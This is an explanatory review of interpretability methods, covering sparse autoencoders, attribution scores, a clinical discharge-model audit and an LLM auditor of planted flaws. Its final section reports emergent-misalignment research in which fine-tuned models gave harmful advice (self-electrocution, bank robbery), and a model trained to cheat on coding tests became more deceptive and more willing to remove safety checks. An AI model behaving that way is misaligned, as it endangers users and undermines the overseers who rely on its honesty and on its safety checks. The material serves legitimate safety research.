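# What partial interpretability methods can explain about unexpected model behaviour, and how progress is judged

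## What it means to explain unexpected model behaviour

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out why a trained model produces the outputs it does. It is needed because nobody writes down the procedure a model follows. Engineers choose an architecture and a training process, which adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights until the model does well at its task. A developer can inspect every weight and repeat every run exactly, and still not know why the model gave one answer rather than another. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the strange paradox of the field, in which researchers know the parts completely but have very patchy knowledge of the whole.

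Current interpretability tools only partially explain model behaviour. Some score the words of a prompt by their influence on the answer, some list the internal patterns that were active, and some look for the training examples behind a recurring behaviour. When a model does something its developers did not expect, it becomes important to know how useful these partial explanations are.

### From tokens to an answer

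A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, units called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP) does further work on the current token alone. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

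$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a$ is what attention adds and $f$ is what the feed-forward block adds. The list $h_i^l$, the numbers for one token at one layer, is an *activation*. After the last layer the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the model picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the whole process again for the next.

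Every component adds its output to one running sum, known as the residual stream, so a much later layer can use what an early layer added. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel.

Unexpected behaviour can also come from the software around the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which only returns probabilities, from the system, which adds a rule for picking tokens and perhaps tools, hidden instructions or other models. People interact with the system, so a strange reply may come from an unlucky pick of an improbable token or a search tool that returned a bad page. In such cases, a study of the network's internals may find nothing odd.

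### Unexpected to whom?

Unexpected behaviour is a gap between what somebody predicted and what the model did. This definition is deliberately relative, because an output that surprises a user can be routine to a developer. It also fits what philosophers of science say about explanation. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, an explanation closes the gap between the current best theory and the phenomenon by showing why the phenomenon was to be expected.

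Successes as well as failures can be unexpected, because a model may reach the right answer by a method nobody anticipated. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe a small model that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators understood only in retrospect. They also mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model scores well on a test set full of fishermen holding fish, and its reliance on fingers may stay hidden until someone tests it on a photo of a fish in the water.

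### Three questions about one wrong date

In an invented case, a user pastes in a notice from a museum in Leeds, England, and asks for the opening date in words. The notice gives the date as 3/4/1987 and adds that American visitors may pay $6 at the desk. The model answers "March 4, 1987", but the museum opened on 3 April, and the user expected the British reading because of the address.

Asking why a model did something unexpected can mean at least three different questions: which part of the input drove the answer, which internal computation produced it, and which training data instilled the habit. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces these questions to separate research communities and argues that the communities mostly use the same techniques: changing something and watching the output,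 computing gradients (how sensitive the output is to a tiny change), or fitting a simple linear model to the complicated one. Because the techniques are shared, it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

Suppose an investigator replaces the dollar sign in the notice with a pound sign, and the model now writes 3 April. Changing other words in the notice makes no difference. This shows that the dollar sign caused the error, but not how the model got from the dollar sign to the wrong date. The dollar sign might activate a broad representation of American text, which would also affect spelling, or the model might have a narrow link from dollar signs to month-first dates. Either mechanism would produce the results the investigator saw.

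Suppose a colleague who has not heard about the dollar sign finds a pattern in a middle layer that is active on American text, removes it, and gets the right date. The colleague has found something true about the computation, but still does not know what in the notice activated the pattern or where the model learned the habit.

Someone else goes through the training data and finds a batch of examples, from a late round of training, in which a contractor had written out every numeric date month first. Retraining without the batch makes the error vanish. This settles the origin, and leaves it a mystery why the model stumbles on this notice while it handles a hundred other British ones correctly. (It is also an expensive experiment. Testing training examples one by one takes a new training run for each, so, as Zhang and colleagues explain, researchers usually estimate the effect from gradients,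 under assumptions that large networks need not satisfy.)

### Features, and why single neurons will not do

An account of the computation has to describe it in terms of some unit. The neuron, a single position in the list of numbers, is the natural choice, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, gives the example of a neuron that is active both for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

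The leading hypothesis for why one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A direction is a particular pattern across many neurons, and each concept has its own. Researchers call such a pattern a *feature* when they treat it as standing for one concept.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, which shows why overlap can be a good bargain. Two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), share a single number:

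$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

A positive $h$ means that $f_1$ is present and a negative $h$ means that $f_2$ is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the result looks the same as when neither is. If each occurs independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, and the scheme recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. For $p = 0.01$ that is about 99%, so rare features can share a dimension with little loss. The readout needs a nonlinear step, because the best purely linear readout recovers only half the variance, however rare the features are.

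Shi and colleagues caution that neurons responding to more than one feature do not prove superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features do not overlap.

For a real network nobody has the list of features, so researchers have to estimate it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does this with a small extra network, which they train on activations collected from the model. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

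$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + c$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list $z$ is much longer than $x$, and training pushes most of its entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature, each entry of $z$ gives that feature's strength on this token, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild the activation from the few features that are active. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has this simplest form in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025):

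$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty, equal to the sum of the strengths of all active features multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher picks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the result as competition, in which a feature's strength has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty it adds. If $\lambda$ is too low, so many features are active at once that the list is hard to read, and if it is too high, the reconstruction is less accurate. Several later designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few features.

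This loss has no term for meaning, so people or other language models label features afterwards, for example as "American text", by looking at the passages that activate them. The loss also sometimes rewards the wrong thing, because one active feature adds less to it than two. Shi and colleagues discuss a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also represents its first letter. Anyone who checked only the S feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the letter.

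### Reading and intervening

*Reading* a model's internals means recording activations and looking for correlations. SAEs are used for this, as are probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from activations. *Intervening* means changing an activation while the model runs and seeing what happens to the output.

In the Leeds example, even if the "American text" feature were active in 95 of 100 wrong dates and in hardly any of the right ones, this would not show that it caused the errors. The dollar sign might activate the feature and separately cause the month-first reading, with the feature playing no part in the error. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would look the same in either case. A better test is to set the feature to zero and leave the dollar sign in place. If the date changes, the feature helped cause the error.

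Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly concludes from its own SAE features that selectivity, "however striking, is not by itself evidence of causal use".

Interventions include ablation, which removes a component's contribution; steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations; and patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checking whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, that activation carries what differs between the two prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether it also carries what they have in common, such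 as the fact that the answer should be a city.

A successful intervention proves less than people often claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If the model's activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the edit has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold under a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

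An edit can also mislead by pushing the model into a state that it never reaches by itself, where its behaviour may be an artefact of the edit. It can also change more than its label suggests. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always vary together in the data, a method cannot separate them. Similarly, removing "American text" might also remove "tourist information". Intervention is still the only one of the two that tests a causal claim, because it can show the claim to be wrong.

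The distinction applies to inputs and training data as well as activations. Swapping the dollar sign for a pound sign intervenes on the input, which is called a *counterfactual experiment*, and retraining without the contractor's batch intervenes on the training data. Gradient-based scores estimate the results of such experiments.

### Ways of being partial

An explanation can be correct but cover only one prompt. Attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another and the output, have this limitation by design. A less discussed problem affects circuits, which are sets of components that together perform some task. Researchers often judge a circuit by its average fit over many prompts, but Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which circuits approximated the model well on average and badly on individual prompts. This is arguably the worse problem for explaining unexpected behaviour,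 since the case that needs explaining is often the one that departs from the average.

Some explanations cover only a single layer. An SAE trained on layer 20 can show that "American text" is represented there, but not how earlier layers computed it or what later layers do with it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same limitation, since it turns one activation into a passage of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that this text is sometimes wrong.

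SAEs also fail to rebuild part of the activation. In a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, they accounted for at least 65% of the variance, according to figures that Shi and colleagues collect. Variance measures how much the activations vary, which can differ a great deal from how much that variation affects the model's output, so 65% of the variance is not necessarily two thirds of an explanation. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers isolated a component holding a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in the activation pattern for a concept. When they replaced it with the corresponding component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing everything except that component did this in 5%. The models were proprietary and Shi and colleagues found no replication,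 so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The missing part can also affect the model's overall performance. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Other studies measure the share of influence that passes through unexplained remainders, or the share of prompts for which the researchers found their own explanation satisfying. These percentages have different denominators and cannot be converted into one another.

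Finally, an explanation may rest on correlation alone, like the 95 wrong dates out of 100 before anyone had set the feature to zero.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how precise an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose, and that a crude intervention requires less precision than a guarantee. The user in Leeds can write "3 April" in the notice and needs no further explanation. A developer with British customers will want to find the contractor's batch. Someone certifying that no other currency sign, spelling or place name can flip a date needs to know how the model handles dates across all such prompts, which none of the three investigators found out.

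## What input attribution showed about a hospital discharge model

Hospitals can use forecasts of which patients will go home the next day to plan beds and staff. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, trained a small language model to make these forecasts from clinical notes. They then used input attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, to find which words the forecasts depended on. The word "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the highest-scoring, so the model was partly forecasting discharge from notes in which someone had already planned it.

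### The task and the retraining

Cho and colleagues used data from 1,956 elective spine operations at one academic medical center. In 438 cases, the patient went home the day after surgery. They started with BioClinicalBERT, a model already trained on clinical text, and trained it further to estimate the probability of next-day discharge from up to 512 tokens of notes.

The researchers filtered the notes by date to keep later information out of the input. For patients discharged the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, they dropped notes from the day before discharge onwards. But a date filter cannot remove a plan that a doctor has already written down, such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", and this one may have made the problem worse. As described, it kept notes from the day before discharge for next-day patients and removed them for everyone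 else. If the longer-stay patients contributed notes from later days, phrases like "home tomorrow" would remain mostly in the notes of next-day patients.

Cho and colleagues computed SHAP scores (explained below) for the tokens in the training notes and averaged the absolute values for each token. They flagged a token if its average was in the top quantile and it appeared on a list of discharge-related terms they had drawn up beforehand. They then replaced the flagged tokens in the training notes with a mask token, such as "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", and retrained the model with the same settings. They did not change the validation and test notes, so both models were tested on the same text.

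| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Precision is the share of predicted next-day discharges that happened, and recall is the share of actual next-day discharges that the model predicted. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random next-day patient above a random longer-stay patient. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It improves when a model separates patients better and also when its probabilities are better calibrated, meaning that about 70% of patients given a 70% forecast go home the next day. Separation got slightly worse here, so the improvement in Brier score presumably came from calibration.

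These differences amount to few patients. The group's earlier paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), describes a test set with 88 next-day patients. In such a test set, the original model would find about 60 of them and raise 38 false alarms, and the retrained model would find 50 and raise 26. Neither paper gives confidence intervals.

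### What the scores contributed

The retrained model was more cautious, and its SHAP scores for discharge words were lower. It is less clear that these changes came from the choice of which words to mask. Masking random words might also have made the model more cautious, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control. They also mention that the mask token could itself become a signal. In the training notes, masks stood exactly where discharge words had been, while the test notes contained no masks. A model that had learned to associate masks with discharge would therefore predict discharge less often at test time, as the retrained model did.

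Some of the masked words were arguably legitimate evidence. If a surgeon writes "home tomorrow" on the day of surgery, that information is available when the model makes its forecast, and a bed manager would want the model to use it. The note is unhelpful only to someone who wants to learn more than the surgeon already knows. Cho and colleagues accept that their method cannot distinguish valid planning from leakage.

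SHAP did not find the cue unaided either, because only tokens on the prepared list were masked. In an earlier study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues. They tested whether three types of explanation, including attribution, would reveal the cue to a user who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not use. The discharge study was an easier case, in which the scores helped to confirm a suspicion.

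In the earlier paper, the group trained other classifiers on masked notes combined with structured patient records. All three tree-based classifiers stopped predicting next-day discharge at the usual 50% threshold, but this may have little to do with masking. The published figures imply that only 4% of the patients in that evaluation went home the next day, against 70 of 313 (22%) in the unmasked comparison, so the two evaluations do not seem to describe the same patients.

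### Shapley values and integrated gradients

SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. Here the players are the inputs, and what they share is the difference between the model's output with all of them present and with all of them absent. Take the inputs in some order, add them one at a time, and record how much the output changes as each one arrives. The Shapley value of input $i$ is its average change over all possible orders:

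$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all inputs, $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Most models cannot run with parts of their input missing, so someone has to decide what "absent" means. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) analyses a simple option, in which absent inputs take their values from a fixed reference input, the *baseline*. (This is different from a baseline in the sense of a simpler method that a tool must beat.) *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which instead averages the output over the values that the absent inputs could take given the present ones. Software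 usually approximates this average, often by treating the inputs as independent. Since $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets, an exact calculation is infeasible for a long clinical note, so Cho and colleagues estimated the scores by sampling.

*Integrated gradients* is the other standard method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulate the gradient along it:

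$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a fixed baseline, the scores from either method add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*. Researchers can also apply the same formulas to a model's internal features.

### Equal scores, unequal effects

For $f(a,b) = 10ab$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the output rises from 0 to 10, so the two scores must add up to 10.

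Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If $a$ is added first, the output stays at 0 until $b$ is added, which raises it by 10. If $b$ is added first, adding $a$ raises the output by 10. Each input's average contribution is therefore 5. Integrated gradients uses the line from baseline to input, which runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $a$ at each point is $10b = 10\alpha$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 5. By symmetry, the attribution to $b$ is also 5.

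So both methods give each input 5, yet removing either one takes the output from 10 to 0. Someone who read "5" as "the output would fall by 5 without this input" would be wrong by a factor of two. Other functions share these scores and respond differently:

| Function | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Fall in output when $a$ alone goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10ab$ | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| $5a + 5b$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
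| $10(a + b - ab)$ | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the last function, either input is enough by itself. A model might respond this way to a clinical note that contains both "discharge" and "dc", so that deleting one word changes nothing but deleting both changes the output a great deal. An investigator cannot tell from the scores which of the three situations holds. Deleting one word at a time would make redundant words look irrelevant, so the investigator also has to delete them together.

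The baseline matters as much as the formula. For $10ab$ at $(1,1)$, a baseline of $(0,1)$ gives $a$ all 10 points and $b$ none, because $b$ is the same in the baseline and the input. With a baseline of $(-1,-1)$, the output is 10 at both the baseline and the input, and $a$ and $b$ both score zero, although setting either to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a list of zeros in place of each token's numbers. A suitable baseline is harder to find for a patient record. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

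The two methods can also disagree when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zeros, where integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ and the Shapley method splits it equally. They say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. The averaging in SHAP can also attribute output to inputs that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. The version of Shapley that averages over the data distribution gave nonzero scores to the other seven because they were correlated with those three.

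The discharge words probably often occur together, so correlation is a particular concern. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each trained model, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair). If two inputs are interchangeable, their order flips in up to half of all retrainings. Of 77 public datasets surveyed, 68% showed this instability. The remedy is to average scores over many trained models and report ties. Averaging over 25 or more models brings the flip rate below 1%. Cho and colleagues computed their scores from one model, so the random seed could have affected which of two near-synonyms passed the cut-off.

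Attribution methods also have their own biases. In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), plain gradients were strongly biased towards the beginning of a text, while integrated gradients spread its scores more evenly but scored full stops higher than commas. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews results showing that SHAP and integrated gradients can give importance to inputs with no statistical link to the outcome. Such a score may still describe the model accurately, because the model can use an unrelated input to cancel noise in another, but it would mislead anyone looking for causes of early discharge. Randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights, check whether an attribution map depends on training.

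### The impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalised the problem in the table. They considered someone who wants to know how a model behaves near an input $x$ when one feature changes by up to $\delta$. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, or a radiologist whether the prediction depends on a watermark. The person has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output changes or that it stays flat, using only the attribution scores.

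The theorem covers methods that are complete and *linear*. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around $x$, and the baseline puts at least some weight outside the neighbourhood in question.
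- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these conditions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. With a single input and a fixed baseline this is easy to see, because completeness sets the score to $f(x) - f(x')$. That number depends only on the two endpoints, and the curve may be rising, falling or flat as it passes through $x$. Since a given score is compatible with either hypothesis, any test based on scores alone satisfies

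$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present and specificity the worst-case probability of rejecting it when it is absent. A coin flip does as well as that.

This claim is about guarantees over a whole class of models. It does not show that SHAP is wrong about any particular network, and real training might produce networks for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues found that, for a very simple family of polynomials with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the score disagreed with the true local direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular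 data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

The theorem does not apply directly to deleting a word, because a word's presence is not a continuous quantity. The three functions in the table show that the same ambiguity arises anyway.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also show what an investigator can recover by fixing the question first and then running the model many times. Suppose the question is whether the output ever moves by at least $\varepsilon$ as one feature varies within $\delta$, and suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the input. A test that tries $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

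$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 1% change in output and a 5% change in the feature, each query has a 40% chance of exposing the dependence, so five queries have a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The guarantee also depends on $L$, which developers rarely know for a large network.

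An investigator can test directly whether the discharge model's forecast depends on the discharge words in a note by running the note with and without them, which takes only two evaluations. Cho and colleagues do not report this test. Its result would not depend on a choice of attribution formula, but the investigator would still have to choose what to replace the deleted words with, and the test would not show whether those words were legitimate evidence.

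### A blinded test with planted flaws

Someone still has to think of the questions for direct testing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could think of them. They used public data on 19,435 stroke patients to train four kinds of model for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight clean models. The first underestimated the risk of a subgroup, the second reversed the effect of a risk factor, and in the third the predicted risk jumped implausibly at some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. The subgroup and jump flaws shifted the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by 1.0, enough to move a 50% risk to 27% or 73%.

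The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could write code and get predictions for any patients it made up, but it could not see the weights or any patient data. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones were flawed. A program judged its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on one model, which had the smallest of the planted reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 24 cases, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws caught all 24, but they knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had no such list, but its prompt named the three kinds of problem to report. The results therefore don't show how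 well it would find a kind of flaw that its prompt didn't name.

It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the program could check, 655 (60%) failed, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports had some basis in the model. In 412 of them, the reported effect was present on average but below the threshold of 0.25 log-odds. Nearly all of these were small steps in tree-based models, whose predictions move in steps by construction. Another 79 held for at least 5% of patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described something the program could not find in the model.

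The auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs where it found the flaw. This ranking is of limited help to users, who don't know whether there is a flaw to find. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six.

Seeing the weights would probably not have changed much. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study on simulated patients, found that GPT-6 Astra could recover planted relationships without tools by reading the weights of a network that had 353 of them, but became unreliable at 3,457. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and did as well with only the networks' predictions as with their weights.

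Liu and Yang also asked the auditor for relationships in the clean models that medical knowledge would not predict. They tested whether each relationship held in patients who joined the trial later, with the right sign and a 95% interval excluding zero. For comparison, they ran a regression scan, a program that picks the strongest relationships directly from the training data.

| Source | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed a check on the training data |
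|---|---|---|
| Language model | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The comparison of 11% with 28% somewhat disadvantages the language model, because the scan's shorter list contained only its strongest candidates. After the check on the training data, the two percentages are about equal. Some relationships turned up in several models. When each is counted once, 19 of the language model's relationships held, and the scan had also found 16 of those. The auditor's descriptions closely reproduced the models' predictions, with an average $R^2$ of 0.976, so misreading the models does not explain why most of the unexpected relationships failed. Liu and Yang conclude that much of what a flexible model contains beyond the established risk factors is noise, which a faithful description also reproduces.

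## What sparse features showed about models that turn broadly harmful

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset, in this case 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. They expected the model to write insecure code, but it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

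Betley and colleagues measured misalignment with a second model, which scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it is benign) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and was reasonably coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, by this measure, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the change.

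### From 2.1 million features to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside the model. They first showed that the effect isn't limited to training on code. Training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects also produced it. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

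They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before any chat training. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as "hey I feel bored", and averaged each feature's strength over the tokens. The quantity of interest is the difference

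$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$. Wang and colleagues averaged this difference over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by it, and kept the top 1,000.

A feature whose activation rises may be a by-product of the change, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features and graded the answers. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. This left ten features that made the original model misaligned. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations made those models behave better.

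They interpreted the ten features only after this, by reading the texts that activated each one most. The strongest feature was tenth in the original ranking. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime pilots joking about shelling mansions, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the other nine relate more or less directly to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

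The individual words that activate the toxic persona feature often look harmless. But some evidence for the persona reading does not depend on the SAE. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. The model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona in the text it wrote before answering.

Finally, they retrained the model that had learned to write insecure code, using either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps with four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. This repair is useful, but it doesn't require an SAE, and any theory in which the misalignment is a shallow change would predict that it works. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health data seem to have stopped the tendency to write insecure code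 from spreading to other behaviour without removing it.

### The feature as a warning sign

The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also became more active before misalignment appeared. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples and found misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already substantially more active at 5%, where the misalignment score was still zero. This early rise predicted the effect of a higher proportion of bad examples, since nobody had found misbehaviour in the 5% models.

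A stronger case is a version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests then showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. By contrast, models fine-tuned on human-written answers gave some responses that the grader called misaligned, but the feature was hardly more active. Most of these models were also somewhat incoherent, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the models probably had a different problem.

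Features whose activation fell during fine-tuning also matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, tested the 1,000 features that had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that best restored alignment did not make the original model very misaligned when suppressed. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to weaken the model's usual character as well as strengthen a bad one, and the toxic persona feature is only part of the change.

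### Ranking features by their effect

Steering requires generating many new answers for each feature, so Wang and colleagues tested only the features that had risen most. The 2025 procedure would therefore have missed any important feature that rose only slightly.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models from three families. Among the features they steered, a feature's place in the activation ranking did not correlate with how well it produced misalignment.

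*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) had already proposed a different ranking, which applies input attribution to features inside the model. The ideal way to measure a feature's effect on a completion, meaning one possible answer to a prompt, would be to reset the feature to its average level and see how much the loss $L$ on that completion rises. The loss is higher when the model assigns the completion a lower probability. Resetting feature $i$ means replacing $a_t \cdot d_i$ with $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$, where $a_t$ is the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Doing this separately for two million features would take far too many runs.

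The gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to $a_t$ gives the slope in every direction at once. Multiplying the slope by the distance to the average gives an estimate of the rise:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

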